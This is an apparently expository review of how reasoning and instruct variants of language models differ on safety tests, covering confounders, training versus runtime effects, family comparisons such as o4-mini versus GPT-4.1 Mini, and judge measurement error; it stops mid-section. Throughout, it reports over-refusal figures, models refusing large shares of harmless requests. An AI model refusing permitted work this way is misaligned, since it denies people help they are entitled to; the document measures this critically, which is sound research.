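# Why language model variants differ in safety: evidence from family comparisons, distillation and reasoning suppression

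## Model variants, safety scores and the causal question

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. What it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Developers usually release several variants of a model, which differ in their training or in how they run. A common pair is an instruct model, which answers directly, and a reasoning model, which writes a long reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. Variants often score differently on safety tests, which check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and still helps with harmless ones.

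OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini and its instruct model GPT-4.1 Mini are one such pair. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026), a study of 18 models, tested both on the same prompts. Each run included 100 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects such as historical violence. o4-mini refused 96% of the harmful requests and 49% of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1 Mini refused 90% of the harmful requests and, judging by its published scores, about 7% of the harmless ones.

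A developer who has built a pair like this and wants to remove the needless refusals can't tell from the refusal rates which change to undo, because the rates fit three explanations equally well. Writing the trace may lead the model to treat innocent questions as suspect, in which case switching the trace off would fix the problem. The training that taught the model to write traces may also have permanently changed its answers, in which case switching the trace off would do nothing or even make matters worse. Or reasoning may be irrelevant, and the two models may simply have learned from different safety examples.

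### How developers make variants

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces a base model, from which the variants are then trained. Most developers say little about that later training, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for its Olmo 3 family, so outsiders can see what separates one variant from another. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code. The second set included some reasoning traces, so the base model behind the Olmo 3 variants had already been trained on some reasoning traces before the developers set out to train a reasoning model.

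The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce example responses. The examples include traces for a reasoning model but not for an instruct model, and the two sets usually differ in other ways too. For its models with 7 billion weights, the Olmo 3 team used about 2.3 million examples for the reasoning variant, Think, and about 2.2 million for Instruct. Only the Instruct set includes examples of using software tools, about 228,000 of them. Safety prompts make up about 4% of the Think examples and 5% of the Instruct examples. The gap is wider in the following stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better response in each pair. Safety prompts make up roughly 6% of the DPO data for Think and 10% for Instruct.

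In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes several answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In GRPO, a widely used method, each answer earns credit according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. RL's effect on safety depends heavily on what the score rewards. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained an early reasoning model, R1-Zero, with rewards only for correct answers and proper formatting. For the better-known R1, the company added a second RL stage with a safety reward. This reward came from a scoring model trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and it graded the whole response, including the reasoning trace. A comparison between R1 and an instruct model therefore reflects this safety training as well as R1's reasoning.

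The length of RL training matters too. Ettinger and colleagues first trained their 32-billion-parameter Think model for 750 RL steps, then later continued the same run to 2,300 steps on the same dataset, without adding new safety data. Its combined safety score (higher is safer) rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Both versions are reasoning models, so "trained to reason" evidently covers a range of training, and researchers who make claims about its effect on safety need to specify which training they mean.

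Distillation is a cheaper method, in which developers train a student model on a teacher model's outputs. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how four small reasoning models were trained. DeepSeek made two of them, one from a Llama model and the other from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, by SFT on roughly 800,000 samples from R1. DeepSeek used no RL on these students and published no sign of safety training for them. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger teacher and skipped the teacher's RL stages. A student can therefore learn to produce reasoning that looks like its teacher's without the rewards that shaped the teacher's judgement. OpenAI instead trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies inside its trace.

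Hybrid models can respond with or without thinking using one set of weights, and the user switches between the modes with a toggle. According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers usually add a "think" or "do not think" control token to the prompt and fine-tune the model on examples of each. This appeals to safety researchers because switching modes leaves the weights unchanged. However, turning thinking off does not always eliminate it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens per response with thinking on and 4,062 with thinking off. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) also found that the modes were incompletely separated and described the no-thinking mode as a softened form of thinking.

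### Scoring safety

A safety test needs both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. The harmful-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and should be high. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and should be low. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, describe these two aims as in tension, because a developer can nearly always make a model refuse more harmful requests by making it refuse more of everything.

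Many papers report a different number, the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe response. It doesn't measure how models respond to harmless requests. The attack success rate and the harmful-refusal rate also don't always add up to 100%. *One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one automated judge to decide whether a response is unsafe and another to decide whether it is a refusal, and a reply that offers only a safety warning can be neither. Ri and colleagues sort every response into refusal or compliance, so their two rates do add up to 100%. Comparing figures across papers therefore requires knowing which convention each paper uses.

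Safety calibration (Cal) combines the two refusal rates by subtraction:

Cal = harmful-refusal rate − over-refusal rate

The 18-model study adapted Cal from Youden's J, a medical-testing statistic that rises as a test detects more sick people and falls as it wrongly flags more healthy ones. Cal is the harmful-refusal rate minus the over-refusal rate, and it runs from −1 to +1. For example, a hypothetical model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and 30 of 100 harmless ones has a harmful-refusal rate of 0.90, an over-refusal rate of 0.30 and a Cal of 0.60. If 6 of the 10 harmful requests it did not refuse got replies useful to a wrongdoer, its attack success rate is 6%. A model that refuses everything would have the best possible attack success rate, 0%, but a Cal of 0.

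Cal weights missed dangers and needless refusals equally, a choice a developer might reasonably reject. In the 18-model study, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.83 on Cal and o4-mini scored 0.47. The developer needs to explain this 0.36 gap in favour of the instruct model, although ranking the two by attack success rate would put o4-mini ahead.

### Confounders and interventions

A confounder is another difference between two variants that could itself produce the difference in safety. Among the Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights, Instruct has a safety score of 87.6 and Think has 70.7. This 17-point gap may not be due to reasoning alone, because Instruct was also trained on more safety prompts and on different responses, and its preference training favoured brevity. Instruct, the "non-reasoning" variant, had also been through reasoning training. The Olmo 3 team started its SFT from the checkpoint (the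 exact set of weights) that Think had reached after its own SFT, rather than from the base model, because this improved Instruct's scores on other tests.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) ran their own tests on these checkpoints. On one benchmark, the final Think model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of harmful requests and the final Instruct model to 3.9%. They declined to attribute the gap to reasoning because the two branches differ in data and objectives. That seems right, since full documentation lets an investigator list the confounders but does not remove them.

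Removing them requires an intervention, in which the investigator changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. If safety then changes by more than chance would allow, the intervention caused the difference. In an observational comparison, the investigator measures the difference in safety between models as others made them. The family pairs in the 18-model study, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, are observational comparisons.

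### The training effect and the runtime effect

Even a pair with no confounders would leave the developer's question open, because the reasoning variant has had reasoning training and also writes a trace when it answers, and either difference could affect safety. To separate the two, we can write safety as S(t, r), where t is 1 if the model was trained to reason and 0 if it was not, and r is 1 if the model produces a trace before its answer and 0 if it does not. S can be Cal or any other score, provided that the prompts and the method of judging are the same in all four cells. The models must also be the same in every other respect, including the starting checkpoint and the safety data.

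| | No trace (r = 0) | Trace (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training (t = 0) | S(0,0): an instruct model answering as usual | S(0,1): an instruct model that a prompt tells to reason |
| Reasoning training (t = 1) | S(1,0): a reasoning model kept from writing its trace | S(1,1): a reasoning model answering as usual |

A comparison of the two variants in ordinary use gives S(1,1) − S(0,0), the diagonal of the table. Adding and subtracting S(1,0) changes nothing in the total but splits it into two parts:

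S(1,1) − S(0,0) = [S(1,0) − S(0,0)] + [S(1,1) − S(1,0)]

The first bracket is the training effect, the change in safety that reasoning training causes when the model produces no trace. The second is the runtime effect, the change in safety that comes from producing the trace with the weights held fixed.

The split matters most when the parts have opposite effects. In a hypothetical example, an instruct model has a Cal of 0.70. Reasoning training makes the model's judgements worse, so it scores 0.50 without a trace. When it writes a trace, it corrects many of its mistakes and its score returns to 0.70.

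- Training effect: 0.50 − 0.70 = −0.20
- Runtime effect: 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20
- Total difference: 0.70 − 0.70 = 0

Turning the reasoning trace off leaves a model with a Cal of 0.50. A developer who compared only the two released variants would find no difference, might conclude that reasoning is irrelevant to safety, and could then turn the trace off to save computing costs.

Measurements outside safety show that the split between weight and runtime effects can be very uneven. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied why trained models give such similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly. They ran the Olmo 3 Think models normally and then with an empty trace (the S(1,0) cell). On a measure of how much answers differ in meaning, the base model scored 0.32 and Think scored 0.12. Removing the trace did not restore the variety,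 so the loss is in the weights. But it reduced accuracy by 18% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 32% on a coding test. The runtime effect in the same model was therefore close to zero for diversity and large for accuracy, and safety may not follow either pattern.

Reasoning at runtime probably has some effect on safety. An instruct model has to commit to refusing or complying by the first words of its reply, whereas a reasoning model can do so anywhere in its trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the trace matters by generating five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and sampling five answers from each trace. If the outcome were fixed before the trace began, the choice of trace would not affect the answers. In all four models, answers to a prompt were noticeably more uniform when the trace was held fixed. For one request about identity theft, a distilled model complied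 almost every time when it began its trace by trying to work out how someone might commit the crime, and refused every time when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do it.

Ri and colleagues, whose sample included two of the same models, attributed a smaller role to the reasoning trace. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state at the first token of the trace to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. It ranked prompts well, with scores between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then compared each model's usual verdict on a prompt with thinking on and off, and between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same verdict. The findings are compatible if most prompts are settled early and the trace decides a minority. A minority can still change a safety score considerably, since variants' scores differ because of the prompts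 on which their verdicts differ.

The direction of the runtime effect is harder to predict, so developers cannot safely assume it for a new model. *SafeRBench* (2025) used the Qwen3 toggle and reported that thinking made the smallest model riskier, mid-sized models safer, and the largest model riskier. Latif and colleagues used the same toggle on four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion weights and measured more unsafe answers with thinking on at every size, though at 8 billion the increase was small enough to be chance. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect in models that take images as well as text, where attack success was 14.3 to 21.8 percentage points higher with thinking on.

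### Which experiment measures which effect

A comparison of released families measures the left side of the equation plus whatever the confounders add:

observed difference = training effect + runtime effect + confounders

This comparison takes few resources and covers the models that people actually use. It can show that a difference exists and deserves an explanation, but not how much each term contributes to it. A difference near zero does not prove that the terms are small.

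A controlled distillation experiment is meant to measure the effect of training. The investigator trains two students from the same starting checkpoint, one on a teacher's responses with their traces and the other on responses to the same prompts without traces. Because the investigator chooses the data, this design largely removes the confounders found in comparisons of released families. But the student trained on traces will usually write them when tested, so comparing the two students directly still mixes training and runtime effects. To isolate the training effect, the investigator must also test that student without its trace.

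Reasoning suppression is any intervention that stops or shortens a given model's trace, from a built-in toggle to an instruction in the prompt. It is used to estimate the runtime effect. The weights are identical in both conditions, so differences in training data cannot explain the result. However, the S(1,0) score, measured with reasoning suppressed, can be misleading. Karouzos and colleagues called their empty trace an out-of-distribution intervention, meaning that it put the model in a situation unlike its training, and a model may answer badly simply because the situation is unfamiliar. A hybrid model has been trained to answer with the toggle off, but it may continue reasoning in the answer, as the Qwen3 token counts show, which would tend to make the measured runtime effect too small.

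Suppression is the natural first step for the developer with the puzzling pair because it needs no new training. If removing the trace raises the reasoning model's Cal from 0.47 towards 0.83, the trace was the main cause of the gap. If Cal doesn't change, the gap of 0.36 came from the training effect and the confounders together, and separating those two requires a new training run. If Cal falls, the trace was helping, and the other factors lowered Cal by more than 0.36.

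### The fourth cell

The equation made no use of S(0,1), an instruct model that writes out its reasoning because the prompt tells it to. The cell matters because there is a second route across the table, which adds the trace before it adds the training:

S(1,1) − S(0,0) = [S(0,1) − S(0,0)] + [S(1,1) − S(0,1)]

Both equations are correct, but they can give different shares to training and to the trace. In the invented example, suppose that prompting the instruct model to reason raises its Cal only from 0.70 to 0.72. By this route the trace contributes +0.02 and the training −0.02, compared with +0.20 and −0.20 by the earlier route. The results differ because the effect of a trace depends on whether the model has learned to use one. The terms "training effect" and "runtime effect" therefore refer here only to the route through S(1,0), which is also more practical because a developer with a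 reasoning model can turn off its trace more easily than remove its training.

Some evidence on the fourth cell comes from *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which studied ways to reduce false refusals in models after safety fine-tuning. One experiment added "Let's think step by step" before each test prompt without changing the models' weights. Across four model families, the changes in refusal were small and included both increases and decreases. This suggests that a generic request to reason has little effect on a model's refusals when its training has not prepared it to reason about whether to refuse.

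That is a weaker test of S(0,1) than it may sound. A short cue may produce a few sentences of reasoning, or none, where a reasoning model writes pages, so "r = 1" means different things in the two rows of the table. To fill the cell properly, a study should report how long the prompted traces were and whether they considered the safety of the request at all.

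## Comparing released model families

Much of what people believe about reasoning and safety is based on comparisons of released models, because these are easy to make. How much such a comparison reveals about reasoning depends on how else the two models differ, and an evaluator can learn a lot about those differences before running any prompts.

### Auditing a pair

The evaluator should check whether the models differ in starting checkpoint, size, architecture, release date, post-training data, safety training, provider filters or decoding settings. Any of these differences could confound the comparison. If the developer has published nothing about a property, the evaluator should treat it as a possible difference.

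The starting checkpoint matters because some checkpoints behave far more safely than others. Latif and colleagues tested the Olmo 3 models on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests in 44 categories. The base model with 7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, compared with 8.9% after the SFT stage of the Think variant. A variant trained from the base model would therefore start with an unsafe answer rate about 30 percentage points higher than one trained from the SFT checkpoint.

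Size can matter as much. In the same researchers' tests of Qwen3 with thinking off, the model with 0.6 billion weights had an unsafe rate of 47.1%, compared with 18.3% for the one with 8 billion. Turning thinking on moved the rate by at most 9.1 points at any size, so a mismatch in size could easily outweigh the effect of reasoning. An evaluator can't correct for this by assuming bigger models are safer. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models and found the larger ones more vulnerable in most families.

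The effect of architecture on safety is harder to assess. Dense models use all their weights for every token, while mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many sub-networks. Safety training might shape some of those sub-networks less than others. The safest models Li and colleagues tested were mixtures of experts, but the researchers could not tell whether the architecture was responsible.

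Release date is a proxy for everything a developer learns between one model and the next. Mistral's December 2025 instruct model had an average attack success rate 40.2% lower than that of a much older Mistral instruct model in the same tests. Neither is a reasoning model, but the newer one also has twice as many weights. Confounders such as release date and size often change together.

Post-training data can reduce safety even when it includes safety examples. About 10% of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct was safety prompts, yet the model's unsafe rate on AILuminate, a set of 1,200 harmful requests, rose from 4.8% to 8.9% during preference training. The audit should list safety training separately because developers often design it differently for reasoning models. For R1, for example, DeepSeek based the safety reward on the reasoning trace as well as the answer. Such a reward could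 make a model safer even if the trace contributed nothing to safety at runtime.

The last two properties belong to the test, not the model. Companies that serve models may run separate filters that block a request or a reply. When Latif and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on AILuminate, 17.6% of the prompts resulted in a block or an empty reply, and these were all scored as safe. If a filter covers only one variant, that variant will look safer than it is without the filter.

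Decoding settings control how the model picks tokens and how many it may write. Temperature sets how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token. One Olmo 3 Instruct checkpoint had an unsafe rate of 3.0% to 4.1% on SORRY-Bench at temperatures up to 1.0, and 8.3% at 1.3. A cap on output length is a particular problem for reasoning models, which may run out of tokens before they reach an answer.

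### The five pairs of the 18-model study

The table shows the audit applied to the five pairs in the 18-model study. Each Cal difference is the reasoning model's score minus the instruct model's, so a positive number favours the reasoning model.

| Pair (reasoning / instruct) | Cal difference (95% interval) | Starting checkpoint | Size and architecture | Release dates | Post-training data and safety training |
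|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | +0.17 (+0.10 to +0.25) | Same base model | Same: 671 billion weights, mixture of experts | January 2025 / December 2024, with later updates to both | Different; R1's safety reward graded its trace |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.03 (−0.03 to +0.08) | Different base models | 32 billion / 72 billion weights, both dense | March 2025 / September 2024 | Unpublished |
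| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) | Unpublished | Unpublished | April 2025 for both | Largely unpublished; OpenAI teaches its o-series models to reason about safety policies |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) | Probably the same base model | Same: 235 billion weights, mixture of experts | July 2025 for both | Separate training, details unpublished |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) | Unpublished | Unpublished | June 2025 / February 2025, two model generations | Unpublished |

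The study sent all its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting each model. Its argument that using one intermediary within a pair controls for filters is only partly right, because OpenRouter may send requests for the two variants to different hosts, and a developer may filter its own two models differently. All models ran at temperature 0, with a cap of 500 tokens for instruct models and 4,000 for reasoning models.

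None of the pairs can be shown to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The study excludes the QwQ pair because its models differ in size, then reports that three of four "clean pairs" favour the instruct model. "Clean" is too generous, because the Gemini models come from different generations and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini share a starting checkpoint.

The DeepSeek models are the most closely matched pair in starting point and size, and the only pair in which the reasoning model has a clear advantage. However, that advantage may depend on temperature. In a rerun at temperature 0.7 on a smaller set of prompts, R1's over-refusal rate doubled from 14% to 28% and its Cal fell from 0.71 to 0.60. The rerun did not include V3. If V3's Cal stayed at 0.54, the gap would shrink from 0.17 to 0.06.

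The model families also differ in three ways that the Cal differences don't show. Compared with GPT-4.1 Mini, o4-mini refused 6 points more of the harmful requests and 42 points more of the harmless ones, so it is mainly quicker to refuse. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor on both kinds of request, refusing 6 points fewer of the harmful ones and 7 points more of the harmless ones. R1 did better than V3 on both. Making the model less ready to refuse might fix the o4-mini pattern, but it would not help Gemini, which has become slightly worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If reasoning were the main cause in every family, the patterns would probably be more alike.

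The gaps also depend on the prompts. The study tested the five pairs on 25 harmful requests and 25 real user queries that a moderation filter had wrongly flagged. On these prompts, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both scored a perfect 1.00, and Qwen3 Thinking scored slightly higher than Instruct. With so few prompts, the standard error on each Cal is about 0.14, so the test could have missed moderate gaps. It would probably have detected a gap as large as 0.36, which suggests that o4-mini struggles mostly with prompts that benchmark designers wrote to provoke needless refusals.

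### The Qwen3 pair is two models

The 18-model study calls the Qwen3 pair, which it describes as sharing one base model "with a thinking toggle", its strongest controlled comparison. If that description were right, both variants would have the same weights, and the difference of −0.22 would be purely a runtime effect.

The model cards contradict this. Alibaba's Qwen team, which develops the models, states in the card for Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 that the model "supports only thinking mode". The team's card for Instruct-2507 restricts that model to non-thinking mode. The toggle belonged to the previous Qwen3 models, which were hybrids, as the software developer Simon Willison explains in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*. Nebius (2025), a cloud company that hosts the models, quotes the Qwen team as saying "we decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode". The team chose to train Instruct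 and Thinking models separately to get better quality from each.

The study probably used the July model, but its list of models gives names without version dates, so the April model cannot be ruled out. The April model carried neither the "Instruct" nor the "Thinking" label, and OpenRouter's *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507* page lists the July model under its own identifier. The study also reports that Qwen3 Thinking's reasoning could not be switched off through the API, which is consistent with a thinking-only model but not with one that has a reasoning toggle.

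The July Instruct model also differs greatly from the April model with thinking turned off. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen reports 24.7 for the April model in non-thinking mode and 70.3 for the new Instruct. This jump suggests that Instruct learned to work through problems inside its answers, so it may be a less pure "non-reasoning" model than its name implies. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and room for 32,768 tokens for Thinking, and 0.7 and 16,384 tokens for Instruct. The study departed from both recommendations by using a temperature of 0 and much tighter token caps.

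The two models probably do share a base, as the study claims. Their model cards list the same number of weights, layers and experts, and Li and colleagues say the smaller Qwen3-30B models from the same July series have identical base models. But the two models were post-trained separately, so the −0.22 combines the training effect, the runtime effect and any confounders introduced by the post-training.

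The released Instruct and Thinking models each answered 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts over three runs, with a little overlap in prompts between runs. Instruct was right on 95.3% of the harmful prompts and Thinking on 88.7%, a difference of 6.7 points before rounding. On the harmless prompts, Instruct was right on 69.3% and Thinking on 54.0%, a difference of 15.3 points. The two differences add up to the 0.22 gap in Cal. The models disagreed on 140 prompts, and Instruct was right on 103 of them.

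### A ranking of 32 models

Li and colleagues view reasoning more favourably, based on a much larger sample. They ranked 32 open models from 13 families by attack success rate, averaging each model's worst results over five datasets. The three safest models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, were all reasoning models. The researchers conclude that this "substantiates the significant advantage of integrated reasoning" for safety.

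Attack success rate ignores over-refusal, but the inference that reasoning improves safety would be weak with any metric. OpenAI developed two of the three models at the top, and the sample contains no OpenAI instruct model for comparison. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about written safety policies, and OpenAI may have taken more care over safety data in general. The ranking doesn't distinguish these explanations from a benefit of reasoning. Li and colleagues also suggest that differences between families may reflect how much each company invests in safety research.

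Release date is a second problem. Of the 32 models, eight are conventional instruct models, the newest of which is Gemma 3, from March 2025. Ten are hybrid models, the oldest of which is Qwen3, from April 2025. Any progress that developers made on safety during 2025 would therefore look like a benefit of reasoning in this comparison. Qwen's models from July and September 2025 were much safer than its earlier ones, which suggests that there was such progress.

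Li and colleagues are more cautious about architecture than about reasoning. The top three models are all mixtures of experts, but the researchers decline to credit the architecture because safety data, training methods and alignment efforts "are not directly comparable" across families. That objection is sound, and it applies equally to reasoning.

The argument also starts from the top of the list, but reasoning models are common at the bottom too. ByteDance's Seed-OSS and the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are among the three most vulnerable families. Gemma-3-27B, an ordinary instruct model, is in the top five.

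Three pairs of models in the sample provide better evidence than the ranking. In each pair, the developer trained an instruct model and a reasoning model from the same base, and the two were released at nearly the same time. In the two Qwen pairs, the reasoning model was less safe than the instruct model under ordinary conditions but held up better under the most severe attacks. In the Ministral-3 pair, the instruct model was consistently safer. These results give little support to the ranking's conclusion, although the models in each pair still differ in post-training.

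### The closest released match

Olmo 3 is the best available case for a family comparison because Ettinger and colleagues released the data and the checkpoint from every stage of training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints: the base model, three stages of Instruct, three of Think, and five RL-Zero models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each checkpoint answered unsafely.

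| Stage | SORRY-Bench: Instruct | SORRY-Bench: Think | AILuminate: Instruct | AILuminate: Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After preference training | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| After RL (final model) | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The final Think and Instruct models are both far safer than their base model, which had unsafe rates of 39.0% and 35.4% on the two benchmarks. Think is less safe than Instruct at every stage on both benchmarks. The final gaps are 3.7 and 5.6 points, with 95% intervals that exclude zero. Think and Instruct have the same size, architecture, developer and original base model.

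Latif and colleagues do not name reasoning as the cause even with this match, because the branches were trained with different data and objectives. Instruct's SFT began where Think's had ended, so the top row of the table compares the model before and after one training stage. The unsafe rate fell by about two thirds during that stage. The model learned to answer without a reasoning trace, but it also saw new responses, extra safety prompts and examples of tool use. Any of these might have lowered the unsafe rate, and comparing the checkpoints alone can't establish which did.

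Think and Instruct both went through the same reasoning SFT, so that training cannot have permanently damaged Think while sparing Instruct. If this stage caused damage, later training repaired much of it in Instruct.

Latif and colleagues also set different output limits for the two models, 12,000 tokens for Think and 1,024 for Instruct. They used only harmful requests for this comparison, so they could not measure whether Instruct, which had the lower unsafe rate, also refused more harmless requests.

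The RL-Zero models show how much the training data can matter when the method stays the same. Ettinger and colleagues made them by applying RL to the base model without any SFT or preference training first. The five models differ in the tasks they were rewarded for.

| RL-Zero model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| Mix | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
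| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General | 55.7% | 59.3% |

On SORRY-Bench the range is 45 points, about twelve times the gap between the final Think and Instruct models. The General model is less safe than the base on both benchmarks, perhaps because rewards for answering general requests also encourage a model to answer harmful ones. The instruction-following model is much safer than the base, although a model can have a low unsafe rate because it fails to give useful help rather than because it refuses. Even so, "RL for reasoning" clearly has no single effect on safety that a researcher could infer from one pair of models. A change in training data can easily produce a gap of 4 to 6 points.

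### What reasoning traces add

Investigators who can't control how the models were made might learn more by reading what the models write. The 18-model study used another language model to sort 2,844 reasoning traces into three categories. In a "deliberative" trace, the model treats the choice between helping and refusing as open. In an "assessment" trace, it considers the request but treats the choice as obvious. A "minimal" trace contains little or no reasoning about safety.

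| Trace category | Share of traces | Right on harmful prompts | Right on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | 61% | 81% | 81% |
| Assessment | 18% | 61% | 97% |
| Minimal | 21% | 59% | 89% |

The study calls assessment traces a "diagnostic red flag" because they miss 39% of harmful requests. Yet on Cal, the study's own metric, they score 0.58, close to the 0.62 for deliberative traces. The scores are close because assessment traces wrongly refuse only 3% of harmless prompts, compared with 19% for deliberative traces. The categories differ mainly in how readily the model refuses, and only slightly in how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

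This pattern could arise because models deliberate on some prompts and not on others. To check, the study compared deliberative and assessment traces on 297 prompts that had received both. Deliberative traces were still right more often on harmful prompts (82.6% against 59.3%) and less often on harmless ones (79.4% against 96.5%). The study infers that the style of reasoning explains the difference.

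Matching by prompt controls for prompt difficulty but not for model identity, because different models wrote the two kinds of trace. If one model always deliberated and refused readily, while another always assessed and was reluctant to refuse, the same pattern would appear on identical prompts even if neither model's trace influenced its answer.

The results from real models give reason to worry about this. Qwen3 Thinking deliberated in 85% of its traces and refused 89% of harmful prompts and 46% of harmless ones. GPT-5 Mini deliberated in 43% and refused 60% of harmful prompts and 3% of harmless ones, so its accuracy on each type (60% and 97%) was almost exactly that of an assessment trace. Model identity may not account for the whole pattern, since o4-mini rarely deliberated but refused often. The study also states that the pattern holds within each model, but it gives no per-model figures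 to check this.

Another of its results shows directly that the model itself matters, even when the prompts and trace category are the same. On prompts where both R1 and Qwen3 Thinking deliberated, R1 was right on 95% of the harmful ones and 73% of the harmless ones, compared with 86% and 57% for Qwen3 Thinking.

The study makes a related argument from the 103 prompts that Qwen3 Instruct got right and Qwen3 Thinking got wrong. Qwen3 Thinking deliberated on 78.6% of them, which the study takes as evidence that the model "overthinks". But the model deliberated in 85% of all its traces, so deliberation was no more common among these errors than overall.

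The 18-model study, run at temperature 0, had only one trace from each model for each prompt. A fairer test would draw many traces from one model on one prompt and compare the answers that follow deliberative traces with those that follow assessment traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues' repeated sampling would suit this.

### What family comparisons do well

Family comparisons can refute claims about the safety of released models as they are, without removing any confounders. For example, some claim that reasoning models are better calibrated than instruct models in the same family. The OpenAI and Qwen3 pairs are counterexamples, whatever the cause of the difference. R1 is a counterexample to the claim that reasoning models are worse calibrated. Someone choosing between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini can also use their scores directly, because any confounding differences are part of the model they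 will use.

Causal claims are harder to refute in this way. Someone who believes that reasoning always improves calibration can explain o4-mini's poor score by saying that reasoning helped, but some other part of OpenAI's training did more harm. More released pairs with unknown training histories can't rule that out, though the explanation becomes less plausible each time someone has to use it.

Family comparisons also help investigators decide what to study. The gap of 0.36 between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini is large enough to justify an experiment, while the gap of 0.03 between QwQ and Qwen 2.5 leaves little to explain. Per-prompt results narrow the search further. Of the 103 prompts that only Qwen3 Instruct got right, 73 were harmless, so a developer could begin by reading Qwen3 Thinking's traces on those 73. The audit then shows which follow-up experiments are possible. Outsiders can retrain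 Olmo 3 with different safety data, starting from the checkpoint where its Instruct and Think branches split, but they can't do this with o4-mini.

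## Checking that the safety score treats both variants alike

Before running a follow-up experiment, an evaluator should check that the safety gap between two variants comes from their behaviour and not from the test. A test may mismeasure one variant more than the other, a problem known as differential measurement error. This error can make two equally safe models appear to differ in safety, and the evaluator will not find the cause by experimenting on reasoning.

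Most safety scores depend on a judge, usually another language model, which labels each reply. Let h be the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, and f the share of safe replies that it flags by mistake. If a model's true attack success rate is a, the judge will on average report:

measured rate = h × a + f × (1 − a)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems each answer unsafely half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from both, yet it reports an attack success rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This means the judge flags 76% of the first system's unsafe replies and 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Because equal overall accuracy can hide such differences, the evaluator needs to know how often the judge misses unsafe replies and how often it flags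 safe ones, separately for each variant.

Errors that affect both variants equally do less damage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It overstates any true score below 75% and understates any score above, so a real gap of 10 points shrinks to 6 but keeps its direction. The same happens to Cal. If h is now the share of refusals that the judge recognises and f the share of compliant replies that it mistakes for refusals, and both are the same for harmful and harmless prompts, then:

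measured Cal = (h − f) × true Cal

Two variants with a true Cal of 0.70 will get the same score if h − f is the same for both. If h − f is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other, they will score 0.63 and 0.49.

### The metric

A metric can favour one variant even when every label is correct, if it counts only one kind of error. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* ranked 17 of its models by harmful-refusal rate and then by Cal. o4-mini fell from 3rd place to 16th, while GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 7th to 1st. The refusal rates explain why:

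- o4-mini: 0.96 − 0.49 = 0.47
- GPT-4.1 Mini: 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83

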